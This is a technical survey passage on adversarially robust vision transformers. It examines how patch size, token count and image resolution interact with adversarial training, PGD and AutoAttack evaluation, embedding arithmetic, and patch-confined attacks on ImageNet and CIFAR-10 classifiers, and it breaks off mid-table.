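# Patch size, token count and input resolution in adversarially robust vision transformers

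## Tokens, adversarial training and robust accuracy

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token), and classifies the image after several rounds in which the tokens exchange information. Like other image classifiers, it is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images instead of clean ones. A network trained this way still loses much of its accuracy under attack, and how much it keeps may depend on two design choices, patch size and image size. Together they determine the number of tokens, while image size also determines how many values the attacker can change. Most of the evidence comes from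 ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and some comes from CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide.

### From pixels to tokens

The basic procedure comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The model cuts a square colour image, H pixels on a side, into non-overlapping squares, P pixels on a side, called token patches. Each token patch holds 3P² numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The model flattens these numbers into a list and multiplies it by a matrix E, which is the same for every patch. The product is the token, a vector of D numbers, and D stays the same throughout the network.

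ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the model with 16-pixel patches. Each patch holds 768 numbers, and the embedding width D is also 768. This is a coincidence, because the Base dimensions come from the language model BERT. With a different patch size, the model would still map each patch to 768 numbers, whether it held 192 (8-pixel patches) or 3,072 (32-pixel patches).

Multiplying by E leaves no trace of where in the image a patch sat, so the network adds a learned position vector to each token. It also puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, and the final state of that vector feeds the classifier. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base model. Each layer begins with self-attention: for every token the network computes a set of weights over all the tokens, and updates the token with the correspondingly weighted sum of vectors derived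 from them. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. Information therefore crosses from one patch to another only in the attention step. (Some designs replace the single matrix E, the PatchStem, with a ConvStem, a short stack of overlapping convolutions.)

The number of image tokens is

N = (H/P)²

and a few common settings give the following values. The last two columns will matter later.

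| Image side H | Patch side P | Tokens N | Values per token patch, 3P² | Input dimension d = 3H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 16 | 196 | 768 | 150,528 |
| 224 | 14 | 256 | 588 | 150,528 |
| 224 | 8 | 784 | 192 | 150,528 |
| 336 | 14 | 576 | 588 | 338,688 |
| 112 | 16 | 49 | 768 | 37,632 |

Halving P quadruples the token count, and so does doubling H. Either change is expensive, because self-attention works on every pair of tokens.

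A trained network cannot move freely between these rows. If H changes, the sequence length changes and the old position vectors no longer match it, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues interpolate them in two dimensions. If P changes, E has the wrong shape. In *FlexiViT*, Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) resize the patch-embedding weights to fit, but show that an ordinary vision transformer still performs poorly at patch sizes it was not trained on. They therefore vary the patch size at random during training. Comparing patch sizes thus usually requires a separate training run for each value of P, but one network can be reused to compare resolutions.

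### The adversarial training objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small on images x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss an attacker can cause near it:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

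Here δ is the perturbation and S, the threat model, is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximisation is the attack on one image, and the outer minimisation is the training. A network that brought this quantity close to zero would be safe against every perturbation in S. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation.

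The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from δ = 0 or from a random point in S. If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, it then repeats the step

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, +ε )

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Because the step uses only the sign, every value moves by the same amount α, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. Clipping brings back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original, and a second clip keeps the result a valid image. A single step of size ε from the clean image is the older fast gradient sign method.

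PGD searches a complicated function only locally, so it could miss stronger attacks. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five examples from CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better. However, the images were tiny, and the inputs in the table above have many times more dimensions.

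Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass, so adversarial training on ImageNet typically uses only one to three steps. Using fewer steps seems to lower robust accuracy only slightly. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained the same small convolutional network with different numbers of steps, and its accuracy under attack was 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two.

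### What the attacker may change

A perturbation is a list of d numbers, and a threat model limits its size under some norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Singh and colleagues test at the usual ImageNet radii of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) also uses 4/255 for ℓ∞ but sets the ℓ2 radius to 3, so the two papers' ℓ2 scores are not directly comparable.

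The three radii allow quite different perturbations. At 224 pixels, the ℓ∞ attacker may shift all 150,528 values at once, each by up to 1.6% of the full range. Shifting every value by the maximum gives an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1 and an ℓ1 norm of about 2,360, far above the limits of 2 and 75 for those norms. If the changes are spread evenly, the ℓ2 limit allows only about 1.3/255 per value, and the ℓ1 limit only about 0.13/255. But the ℓ2 attacker can instead shift four values across the whole range, and the ℓ1 attacker can shift 75 of them that far, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

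Robustness under one norm does not guarantee robustness under another. Singh and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, against ℓ∞ perturbations only. Its accuracy was 44.0% under the ℓ∞ attack, 37.5% under ℓ2 and 15.1% under ℓ1. Below, "robust accuracy" means accuracy on ImageNet under ℓ∞ perturbations at 4/255 unless stated otherwise.

Another threat model is the patch attack, in which the attacker may freely change a small region of the image but nothing else. This region, called the attack patch, need not correspond to a token patch, although an attacker may choose to align the two.

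### Measuring robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is ideally the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the threat model, but computing that is intractable, so researchers report the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, this is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

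PGD with a fixed step size and a fixed number of steps (20 in "PGD-20") can be a weak attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this partly to the step size, which matters a great deal and has no single value that suits every network. They also attribute it to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is very confident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it can make the gradient round to exactly zero, so that PGD has no direction to step in.

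Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm with a loss that rescaling does not affect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times.

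AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail to break it. The gradient-based attacks take 100 iterations per run. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published defences, and for 13 of them robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower than the original papers had reported.

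Adversarially trained transformers do not collapse like that, but the gap between their accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack is large enough to matter. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports robust accuracy of 52.98% under PGD-20 and 49.06% under AutoAttack for the same ViT-B on CIFAR-10. Running PGD for 100 steps lowers accuracy only to 52.71%, so too few steps is not the main reason PGD is the weaker attack.

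The gap between PGD and AutoAttack scores varies by network, so a reader cannot convert one to the other by subtracting a constant. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists both scores for four robust ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images. Among them, from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack, a ResNet-101 drops from 46.5% to 42.2%, ViT-B/16 from 52.2% to 49.7%, and Swin-L, a large transformer with attention in local windows, from 63.9% to 62.3%. The two attacks can also rank networks differently. Mo and colleagues trained a small Swin transformer on CIFAR-10 with two variants of adversarial training, MART and TRADES. MART scored higher than TRADES under PGD-20 (49.8% against 49.3%) but lower under AutoAttack (44.5% against 45.7%). A difference of two or three points between patch sizes is therefore not evidence of a patch-size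 effect if one score comes from PGD and the other from AutoAttack.

Running AutoAttack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would be too slow, so the RobustBench leaderboard uses a fixed set of 5,000 that Croce and colleagues drew at random and published. Randomness in the attack hardly affects the score; one ImageNet network's score had a standard deviation of 0.01 points over four random seeds. The choice of images matters more. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.7 points for a sample of 5,000 images and about 1.6 for a sample of 1,000. Two networks tested on the same images share part of that error, so the difference between them is usually more certain than either score, but a gap of half a point is still weak evidence that one network is more robust.

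### Why patch size and resolution are hard to separate

The last three columns of the token table obey a simple identity:

d = N × 3P²

When square images are split into non-overlapping patches, the attacker's input dimension equals the token count times the number of values in each patch. Changing any of these three quantities changes at least one other, so no experiment can vary the token count alone. An experimenter can choose which of the three to hold fixed.

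| Comparison | Example | Tokens N | Values per token patch | Input dimension d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink P, keep H | 224 px: P = 16 to P = 8 | up 4× | down 4× | fixed |
| Raise H, keep P | P = 16: 224 px to 448 px | up 4× | fixed | up 4× |
| Scale H and P together | 224 px, P = 16 to 448 px, P = 32 | fixed | up 4× | up 4× |

Shrinking P at a fixed H is the right test for choosing a patch size once the image size is settled. The attacker has the same image and the same perturbation budget, so a difference in robust accuracy reflects the network and its training. The test cannot separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of fewer pixels per token.

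Designers can test whether a larger input helps overall by raising the input resolution H at a fixed patch size P. The result is a net effect, because the network gets more tokens and perhaps more visible detail, while the attacker gets more values to change. RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for every input size, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the attacker's search space "not fully comparable" between networks.

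Scaling the input resolution H and patch size P together shows whether extra pixels help or hurt when the number of tokens is fixed. Increasing the input dimension this way always puts more pixels in each patch.

A grid of networks trained at several values of H and P allows all three comparisons. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, trained such a grid for clean accuracy, without any attack. Their DeiT-Base, which has the same architecture as ViT-B, reaches 68.2% on ImageNet with 64-pixel images and 16-pixel patches, which give only 16 tokens. Increasing the count to 64 tokens raises accuracy to 76.9% if the patch side is halved and to 78.1% if the image side is doubled. Most of the gain accompanies the increase in token count, and the two methods differ by 1.2 points.

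*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) makes a cleaner fixed-token comparison. With 49 tokens throughout, a Base model scores 64.43% at 224 pixels, 64.65% at 336 and 64.67% at 448. Once the token count is fixed, the extra pixels barely affect clean accuracy. This may not hold under attack, because going from 224 to 448 pixels raises the input dimension from 150,528 to 602,112, which gives an ℓ∞ attacker four times as many values to change.

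Differences in training recipe can easily outweigh the effect of patch size or input resolution. Singh and colleagues list three PatchStem ViT-B networks with the same parameter count, token count and number of operations per image, but their robust accuracies are 43.0%, 50.0% and 53.5%. Comparing two published networks with different patch sizes therefore reveals little about the effect of patch size unless their pre-training, data augmentation and training length also match.

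Mo and colleagues cut CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images into 4-pixel patches, which gives 64 tokens of 48 values each, and attack the images with a radius of 8/255. This setup differs from ViT-B/16 on ImageNet in patch size, image size, token count, input dimension and attack radius, so CIFAR-10 scores are useful only for comparison with other CIFAR-10 scores.

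## How pixel changes add up inside one patch

Smaller patches might resist attack better because they put fewer pixel values into each token. The embedding matrix E builds a token from weighted sums over all the pixels in a patch. An attacker who can shift every pixel slightly can choose the directions so that all the shifts push one of these sums the same way, and a larger patch has more pixels to shift. If this hypothesis is right, larger patches help the attacker from the first layer onwards. The arithmetic supports it for a single token with random weights, but in a simple linear network the attacker's advantage from larger patches disappears by the time the signal reaches the output.

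### The largest change in one coordinate

Each of a token's D coordinates is the product of one row of E with the m = 3P² values in the patch. If the row is e, a perturbation δ changes that coordinate by

e · δ = e₁δ₁ + e₂δ₂ + … + eₘδₘ

With an ℓ∞ radius of ε, no term can exceed ε|eᵢ|. The attacker reaches this limit in every term at once by raising a pixel value by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative. (Pixels that are already almost black or white have less room to move, which the calculation ignores.) The largest possible change is therefore

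ε (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₘ|) = ε‖e‖₁

This holds for any embedding, trained or not, but calculating the size of the change requires an assumption about the weights. A convenient assumption is that the weights are independent Gaussian values with mean zero and variance 1/m, roughly as in an untrained layer designed to keep outputs on the same scale as inputs. The average absolute value of each weight is then √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 times its standard deviation, which is 1/√m. Adding up m of them gives ‖e‖₁ ≈ 0.8√m, so the largest change is about 0.8 ε √(3P²).

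Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less. If each δᵢ is +ε or −ε with equal probability, most of the terms cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of ε times the ℓ2 norm of e. That norm is about 1 for any patch size, so the typical change is about ε.

The table gives the values for ε = 4/255 and an embedding width of D = 768.

| Patch side P | Values per patch, 3P² | Largest change in one chosen coordinate | Change in one coordinate from random signs | Upper bound on the root-mean-square change over all 768 coordinates |
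|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 192 | 0.17 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 14 | 588 | 0.30 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| 16 | 768 | 0.35 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.69 | 0.016 | 0.047 |

With 16-pixel patches, the attacker moves the chosen coordinate 22 times as far as random noise would, and with 8-pixel patches, 11 times as far. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) treats this as the defining property of adversarial noise: its small changes add up where random ones would cancel. The paper also corrects an older argument that the damage from a linear layer grows in proportion to the number of inputs. That would be true if the weights stayed the same size, but typical weights shrink as inputs are added, so the damage grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Doubling the side of a patch therefore doubles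 the largest change, although it quadruples the number of pixels.

No single perturbation achieves this in every coordinate, because each row of E has its own pattern of signs. If the attacker matches the signs of one row exactly, the perturbation is effectively random relative to the other 767 rows, which are independent of it, and their coordinates move by only about ε each. The last column of the table bounds the change to the whole token. The largest singular value of such a Gaussian matrix is about 1 + √(D/m), and δ has length at most ε√m, so the root-mean-square change per coordinate is at most about ε(1 + √(m/D)). This bound is twice the random level for 16-pixel patches and 1.5 times the random level for 8-pixel patches, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.35 and 0.17.

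The pixel values in the datasets of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues have a standard deviation of about 0.2. For a patch with that contrast, a perturbation of 4/255 can rotate the random-weight token by at most about 9 degrees if P = 16 and 7 degrees if P = 8. So the attacker can barely change the token overall but can push it a long way in one chosen direction. The same estimate, 0.8 ε √(3P²), applies to any single direction in token space, not only to the coordinate axes. Whether that push matters depends on how the later layers combine the tokens into one score.

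### From one token to the output

A toy network illustrates what happens next. It applies the random embedding above, then a linear readout that turns all N tokens into a single class score, with no attention or nonlinearity. A trained vision transformer may behave differently.

Suppose first that the score is a weighted sum of all N × D token coordinates, with independent weights of variance 1/(ND), which again keeps the output on the same scale as the input. One pixel's influence on the score is then a sum of D products, each a readout weight times an embedding weight. Each product has variance 1/(ND) × 1/m, so the sum has variance 1/(Nm). Since N × m is the input dimension d, this variance is 1/d and doesn't depend on patch size. The earlier calculation for a single coordinate, with d inputs in place of m, then gives a largest change of about 0.8 ε √d. For a 224-pixel image, this is 4.9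 with patches either 16 or 8 pixels wide.

Counting patch by patch gives the same total. With P = 16 there are 196 patches, each able to shift the score by 0.35/14. With P = 8 there are 784 patches, each able to shift it by 0.17/28. Each small patch contributes a quarter as much, and there are four times as many. (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same √d growth for a wide class of untrained networks.)

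Averaging the tokens appears to favour small patches. If the network computes a score by projecting the mean of all N tokens onto a random unit vector, the attacker can shift every token by 0.8 ε √m along that vector, which shifts the mean by the same amount. The score can therefore move by up to 0.35 with 16-pixel patches but only 0.17 with 8-pixel patches.

But averaging also shrinks the clean signal. If the pixels are independent with standard deviation σ, each token's projection has standard deviation σ, and the mean of N of them has σ/√N. Dividing the attacker's largest change by this gives

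0.8 ε √m × √N / σ = 0.8 ε √d / σ

and once more P has disappeared. The ratio is the more useful measure, because multiplying every score by the same constant changes no decision. A vision transformer's normalisation layers also rescale each token before attention, so the absolute size of a token means little.

| Readout | Quantity | P = 16 | P = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for every token | Largest adversarial change | 4.9 | 4.9 |
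| | Clean standard deviation (σ = 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | Ratio | 24 | 24 |
| Mean of all tokens | Largest adversarial change | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| | Clean standard deviation (σ = 0.2) | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| | Ratio | 24 | 24 |

The ratio of 24 describes random weights applied to images of pure noise, and it would make any classifier useless. In photographs, neighbouring pixels resemble each other and textures repeat, so averaging may shrink the clean signal less than it does for independent pixels. In the extreme case of a texture that repeats exactly every 8 pixels, all the tokens are identical and their mean keeps the full standard deviation of 0.2. The ratio then falls to 1.7 for 16-pixel patches and 0.87 for 8-pixel patches, so in this case the smaller patches have a twofold advantage.

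Training could remove this difference, though. A 16-pixel filter can consist of four copies of one 8-pixel filter, scaled down so that its length is still 1. On the repeating texture, the four copies together double the clean signal while the attacker's largest change stays at 0.35, so the ratio drops to the same 0.87. A wide enough 16-pixel embedding can compute in one step whatever an 8-pixel embedding followed by a linear combination of four tokens can compute. In a linear network, then, a large patch could learn anything that small patches can, so any benefit of small patches must come from the structure of images, from the filters that training produces in practice, or from the nonlinear layers that process tokens before combining them.

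Training can also undo a benefit that the arithmetic predicts. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that average pooling, which replaces small groups of values inside a convolutional network with their means, shrinks the untrained network's gradients, and they expected it to reduce vulnerability. They then trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of three ways of shrinking the feature maps: average pooling, strided convolution and max pooling. The average-pooling networks were the most robust, but the gain was smaller than the theorem predicts. Their gradients grew about tenfold during training, so training had apparently restored much of the sensitivity that averaging removed. These networks had no attention, but a transformer that averages its tokens could compensate in the same way.

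Nonlinear mixing may matter more than anything in the embedding. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) followed perturbations through the layers of an ordinarily trained ViT-B/16, using 500 pairs of clean and attacked images. The attack pushed the class token towards the representation of a different image. In the first three layers, 80 to 100% of the patch embeddings kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their clean versions. The two versions drifted apart in the middle layers and diverged sharply in the last three. This fits the calculation above, in which the token's overall direction barely changes at the embedding. The accumulation hypothesis could still be true, since the later layers may amplify a small change if it is in the right direction. But the size of the change at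 the first layer does not reliably indicate the damage at the last. The study did not vary the patch size, so whether the amplification depends on patch size remains open.

### Compression in the embedding

Patch size also determines whether the embedding has to discard information. In ViT-B/16, the patch and the token each have 768 values, so the embedding matrix E can be invertible, and a later layer could in principle recover every pixel. In ViT-S/16, the token has only 384 values, so at least 384 independent directions of pixel change have no effect on it. With 8-pixel patches, the input has only 192 values, so neither model has to discard information.

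| Patch side P | Values per patch | ViT-S, D = 384 | ViT-B, D = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 768 | must discard at least 384 dimensions | can keep everything |
| 14 | 588 | must discard at least 204 dimensions | can keep everything |
| 8 | 192 | can keep everything | can keep everything |

The compression in ViT-S/16 filters out part of any random noise, since a random projection from 768 dimensions to 384 removes half of the noise's squared length on average. It does much less against an attacker who knows the network. The attacker can move the token along any direction the network uses by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the corresponding pixel weights, regardless of how many dimensions are discarded. Compression protects only by preventing the network from relying on certain pixel patterns, which helps if those patterns are easy to attack and of little use for classification, but does harm if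 the network needed them. Smaller patches remove this constraint in ViT-S, but ViT-B never had it, so a patch-size effect measured on ViT-S may not carry over to ViT-B.

A full-rank embedding can still shrink some directions almost to zero without deleting them. Embeddings from ordinary training seem to do little of this. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) reports an experiment that kept ViT-B/16's patch projection random and frozen throughout training. Accuracy did not fall, and at the largest learning rate tested it rose by 1.7 percentage points to 73.4%, because training became more stable. The paper explains this with the rank argument that a random map from 768 values to 768 should preserve the information in the patch, so the later layers can still learn from it.

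*UniSpace* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. They trained probes to reconstruct the image from different depths of SigLIP2, a vision transformer pre-trained on images and text. Right after the embedding, the reconstruction had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 39.29 decibels, compared with 39.68 when they replaced the trained embedding with a random one. Both figures correspond to a typical pixel error of a little under 3/255, which is smaller than the usual attack radius of 4/255, so the embedding passes on detail at about the scale of an adversarial perturbation. By the last layer the ratio had fallen to 20.96 decibels, a typical error of about 23/255, so most of the loss of detail happens in the transformer blocks. This loss does not show that SigLIP2, which had no adversarial training, is robust, because a deep layer may lose the exact pixel values and still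 preserve, or amplify, the part of a perturbation that changes the predicted class.

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, replaced the first layer of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with one that works on separate patches instead of overlapping windows. They briefly trained the original and modified networks against ℓ∞ perturbations. On 1,000 test images, ℓ∞ robust accuracy was 28.1% with the original layer and 27.4% with the patch layer, a difference well within sampling error. Accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations, which neither network was trained against, rose from 16.7% to 35.4% with the patch layer. When both networks used a smoother activation function, the patch layer also raised ℓ∞ robust accuracy, from 29.6% to 33.4%. So summing over separate patches did not in itself make the network easier to attack.

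Croce and Hein conjecture that the patch layer performs a kind of dimensionality reduction on separate groups of pixels. This would bring the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 threat models closer together, because the two norms of a vector can differ by a factor of up to the square root of its dimension. However, the layer may not reduce rank. Their ablation follows the design of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 4×4-pixel patches. If they kept that size, the ResNet's first layer turns the 48 values in each patch into 64, so it does not have to compress them. The large ℓ2 gain would then need another explanation, perhaps the filters the layer learned.

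### What adversarial training can change in the filters

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, for small perturbations, adversarial training on a mixture of clean images and ℓ∞ attacks is equivalent to penalising the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. In the embedding, this penalty favours rows e for which the largest change an attacker can cause, ε‖e‖₁, is small compared with the clean signal.

Sparse filters and smooth filters can both satisfy this. If a row of length 1 for a 16-pixel patch has a single non-zero weight, the attacker can change the output by at most 0.016, against a clean standard deviation of 0.2, a ratio of 0.08. If all 768 weights are equal, the attacker can change the output by up to 0.43, more than for any other row of this length. But in a patch of nearly uniform colour, the clean pixel values add up in the same way, to a standard deviation of about 5.5, so the ratio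 is again 0.08. A row of random weights has a ratio of 1.7. Training could therefore make the filters sparse, so that there is little to sum, or smooth, so that the image content adds up along with the perturbation. The ratios for the single-weight and equal-weight rows do not depend on P, provided that the larger patch is as uniform as the smaller one, which is less often true of real images.

Researchers have found both kinds in convolutional networks. The clearest example of the sparse kind is on MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues found that their robust network used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, each with one non-zero weight. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, turns such a filter into a threshold, so small changes to a dark pixel have no effect. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports similar filters in a network trained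 against ℓ∞ attacks, but not in networks trained against ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ2 result is what the derivation would predict, because the largest change an ℓ2 attacker can cause depends on the row's ℓ2 norm, which concentrating the weights on one pixel does not reduce. The same study links the thresholds to gradient masking, in which a network looks robust only because gradient-based attacks get no useful signal. It finds no consistent relation between the number of such filters and the network's performance.

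The pattern extends beyond MNIST. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared the 3-by-3 filters of 71 robust networks with those of normally trained networks of the same designs. Almost all the robust networks had many first-layer filters that act on a single pixel position and only mix its colour channels. They suggest that these filters also work as thresholds. In their plots of one CIFAR-10 network, the perturbation disappears from parts of the image after this layer. They left out the first layers of the ImageNet networks, which have larger filters, so the finding is based on small images.

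Two other studies found instead that adversarial training smooths filters. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows that neighbouring weights in first-layer filters become more alike after adversarial training. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) finds that robust filters contain less high-frequency detail and that the first layer's output contains a larger share of low-frequency information.

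Smoothing removes only the rapidly varying, high-frequency part of a perturbation, and transformers may be more vulnerable to the rest. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) tested ViT-B/16 and two other transformers on filtered CIFAR-10 images and found that attacks on them worked mainly through low and middle frequencies. *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (Herrmann, 2022) likewise found that adversarial pixel changes on ImageNet concentrate in the lower frequencies. An embedding that blurred each patch would leave most of such a perturbation in place.

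Croce and Hein plotted ℓ2 perturbations against normally trained networks and saw the token grid in those against transformers, most clearly for DeiT, whose only convolution is its patch embedding. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a vision transformer with separate embedding weights for each patch position instead of one shared matrix. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations against it shifted to lower frequencies. The embedding thus influences what an attack looks like, though neither result shows that it makes the attack stronger.

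Large first-layer filters need not make a network less robust. Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani report that a first layer with large kernels, extra filters and max pooling makes convolutional networks robust without adversarial training. If the adding up of changes across many pixels were the deciding factor, large kernels should have reduced robustness. However, their design changes several things at once, and defences without adversarial training have often failed under stronger attacks.

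None of these filter measurements were made on the patch embedding of an adversarially trained vision transformer, and the results for convolutional networks may not transfer. A row of E for a 16-by-16-pixel patch has 768 weights, while a 3-by-3 colour filter has 27. No ReLU follows the row, so a sparse row cannot act as a threshold by itself. Herrmann mentions a visualisation of the embedding filters of ViT-B/16 after normal and adversarial training, but the accompanying figure shows attention maps.

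One simple check is to take an existing robust network and divide the ℓ1 norm of each row of E by its ℓ2 norm. With 16-pixel patches, this ratio ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to 27.7, when all weights have equal magnitude. Random weights give about 22. Ratios well below 22 in the robust network, but not in a normally trained one, would indicate that adversarial training had reduced accumulation within the patch. Ratios near or above 22 would be harder to interpret because smooth filters also have high ratios, so one would also have to measure the response to clean images. A more direct test would be to adversarially train a network with a frozen random embedding. If robust accuracy did not drop, the later layers could evidently handle the change that accumulates in the patch.

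## Attacks confined to a few patches

An attacker who may change only a small region of an image can fill exactly one token patch or place the region across a boundary, where it partly corrupts several tokens. In adversarially trained transformers, this choice makes little measurable difference. Early attacks on normally trained transformers worked better when they matched the grid, as expected if perturbations do their damage by adding up inside one patch, but later, stronger attacks broke such networks in either position.

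### How one corrupted token affects the others

With 16×16-pixel token patches, a 16×16-pixel attack patch aligned with the grid controls all 768 values of one token patch. If it is centred on a corner where four token patches meet, it controls 192 values in each. In both cases it covers 0.5% of a 224×224-pixel image. Tokens from patches it doesn't overlap enter the first layer unchanged, and the attack then affects them through self-attention.

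Attention weights come from a softmax, which takes the exponential of the score for each pair of tokens and divides by the total, so the weights add up to 1. With 16-pixel token patches there are 197 tokens (196 image tokens and a class token). If all the scores are equal, a corrupted token gets 1/197 of the weight and has little effect. To get half the weight, its score must exceed the others by ln 196 ≈ 5.3. With 8-pixel token patches there are 785 tokens, and the score of a single corrupted token must exceed the others by ln 784 ≈ 6.7. But the 16-pixel attack patch then covers four tokens, which together get half the weight if their scores exceed the others by ln(781/4) ≈ 5.3. In this simple model, smaller token patches help only if the attack patch shrinks with them.

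*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how a trained network can end up with such lopsided scores. Each score is the dot product of a query vector, computed from the token being updated, and a key vector, computed from the token being weighted. If the queries form a cluster far from the keys, moving one key towards that cluster raises its score with every query. In simulations with random tokens, a smaller change was enough when the query and key weights were larger, when the vectors had more dimensions, or when the inputs had a mean further from zero. Normal training produces large weights. In the first layer, the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrix is 0.8 in an untrained network, 61 in ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B. Nobody seems to have measured whether adversarial training keeps this value smaller.

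Comparing other architectures tests this explanation. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, attacked one 16-pixel patch without limiting the size of the change. The fooling rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack turned into errors, was 61.5% for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and 30.6% for a ResNet-50. It was 31.4% for MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into the same patches but has no attention. Swin, whose attention works in local windows, also did about as well as the convolutional networks. So attention across the whole image looks like the main weakness, more than the division into patches. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence, still gives the earlier explanation.

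### Early results on normally trained networks

Gu and colleagues found that the attack's success depends strongly on how the attack patch lines up with the token grid. The fooling rate for DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9% when they placed the patch at random instead of aligning it with the grid. They also took attack patches optimised for one position and moved them without further changes. On the smaller DeiT-Ti, the fooling rate was 2.5% after a shift of one pixel and 29.2% after a shift of 16 pixels, which lands exactly on the next token patch. On a ResNet-18, it was below 0.5% after either shift.

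They then limited the change to 8/255 per value and enlarged the attacked region. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent.

| Side of attack patch | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Ti | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 4.1 | 2.9 | 11.2 | 3.1 |
| 32 pixels | 38.7 | 20.9 | 46.8 | 26.0 |
| 112 pixels | 100 | 98.3 | 100 | 99.1 |
| 224 pixels (whole image) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Enlarging the attacked patch from 16 to 32 pixels per side quadruples its area and covers four token patches instead of one. The fooling rate rises about ninefold for DeiT-S, but it also rises sevenfold for the ResNet-50, which has no token grid, so most of the increase probably comes from the larger area. The transformer's relative disadvantage widens for the larger pair of networks and narrows for the smaller pair. At 112 pixels and above, the attack succeeds on nearly every image, so the networks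 can't be usefully compared.

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) let the attacker change a fixed number of pixels by any amount, but varied how many token patches those pixels could occupy. This separated the effect of concentrating the changed pixels from the effect of their number. They measured robust accuracy on 2,500 ImageNet images.

| Pixels changed | Token patches available | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
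|---|---|---|---|
| About 25 | 1 | 69.0 | 57.0 |
| About 25 | 16 | 67.8 | 39.8 |
| About 25 | All 196 | 68.4 | 49.2 |
| About 250 | 1 | 7.9 | 24.0 |
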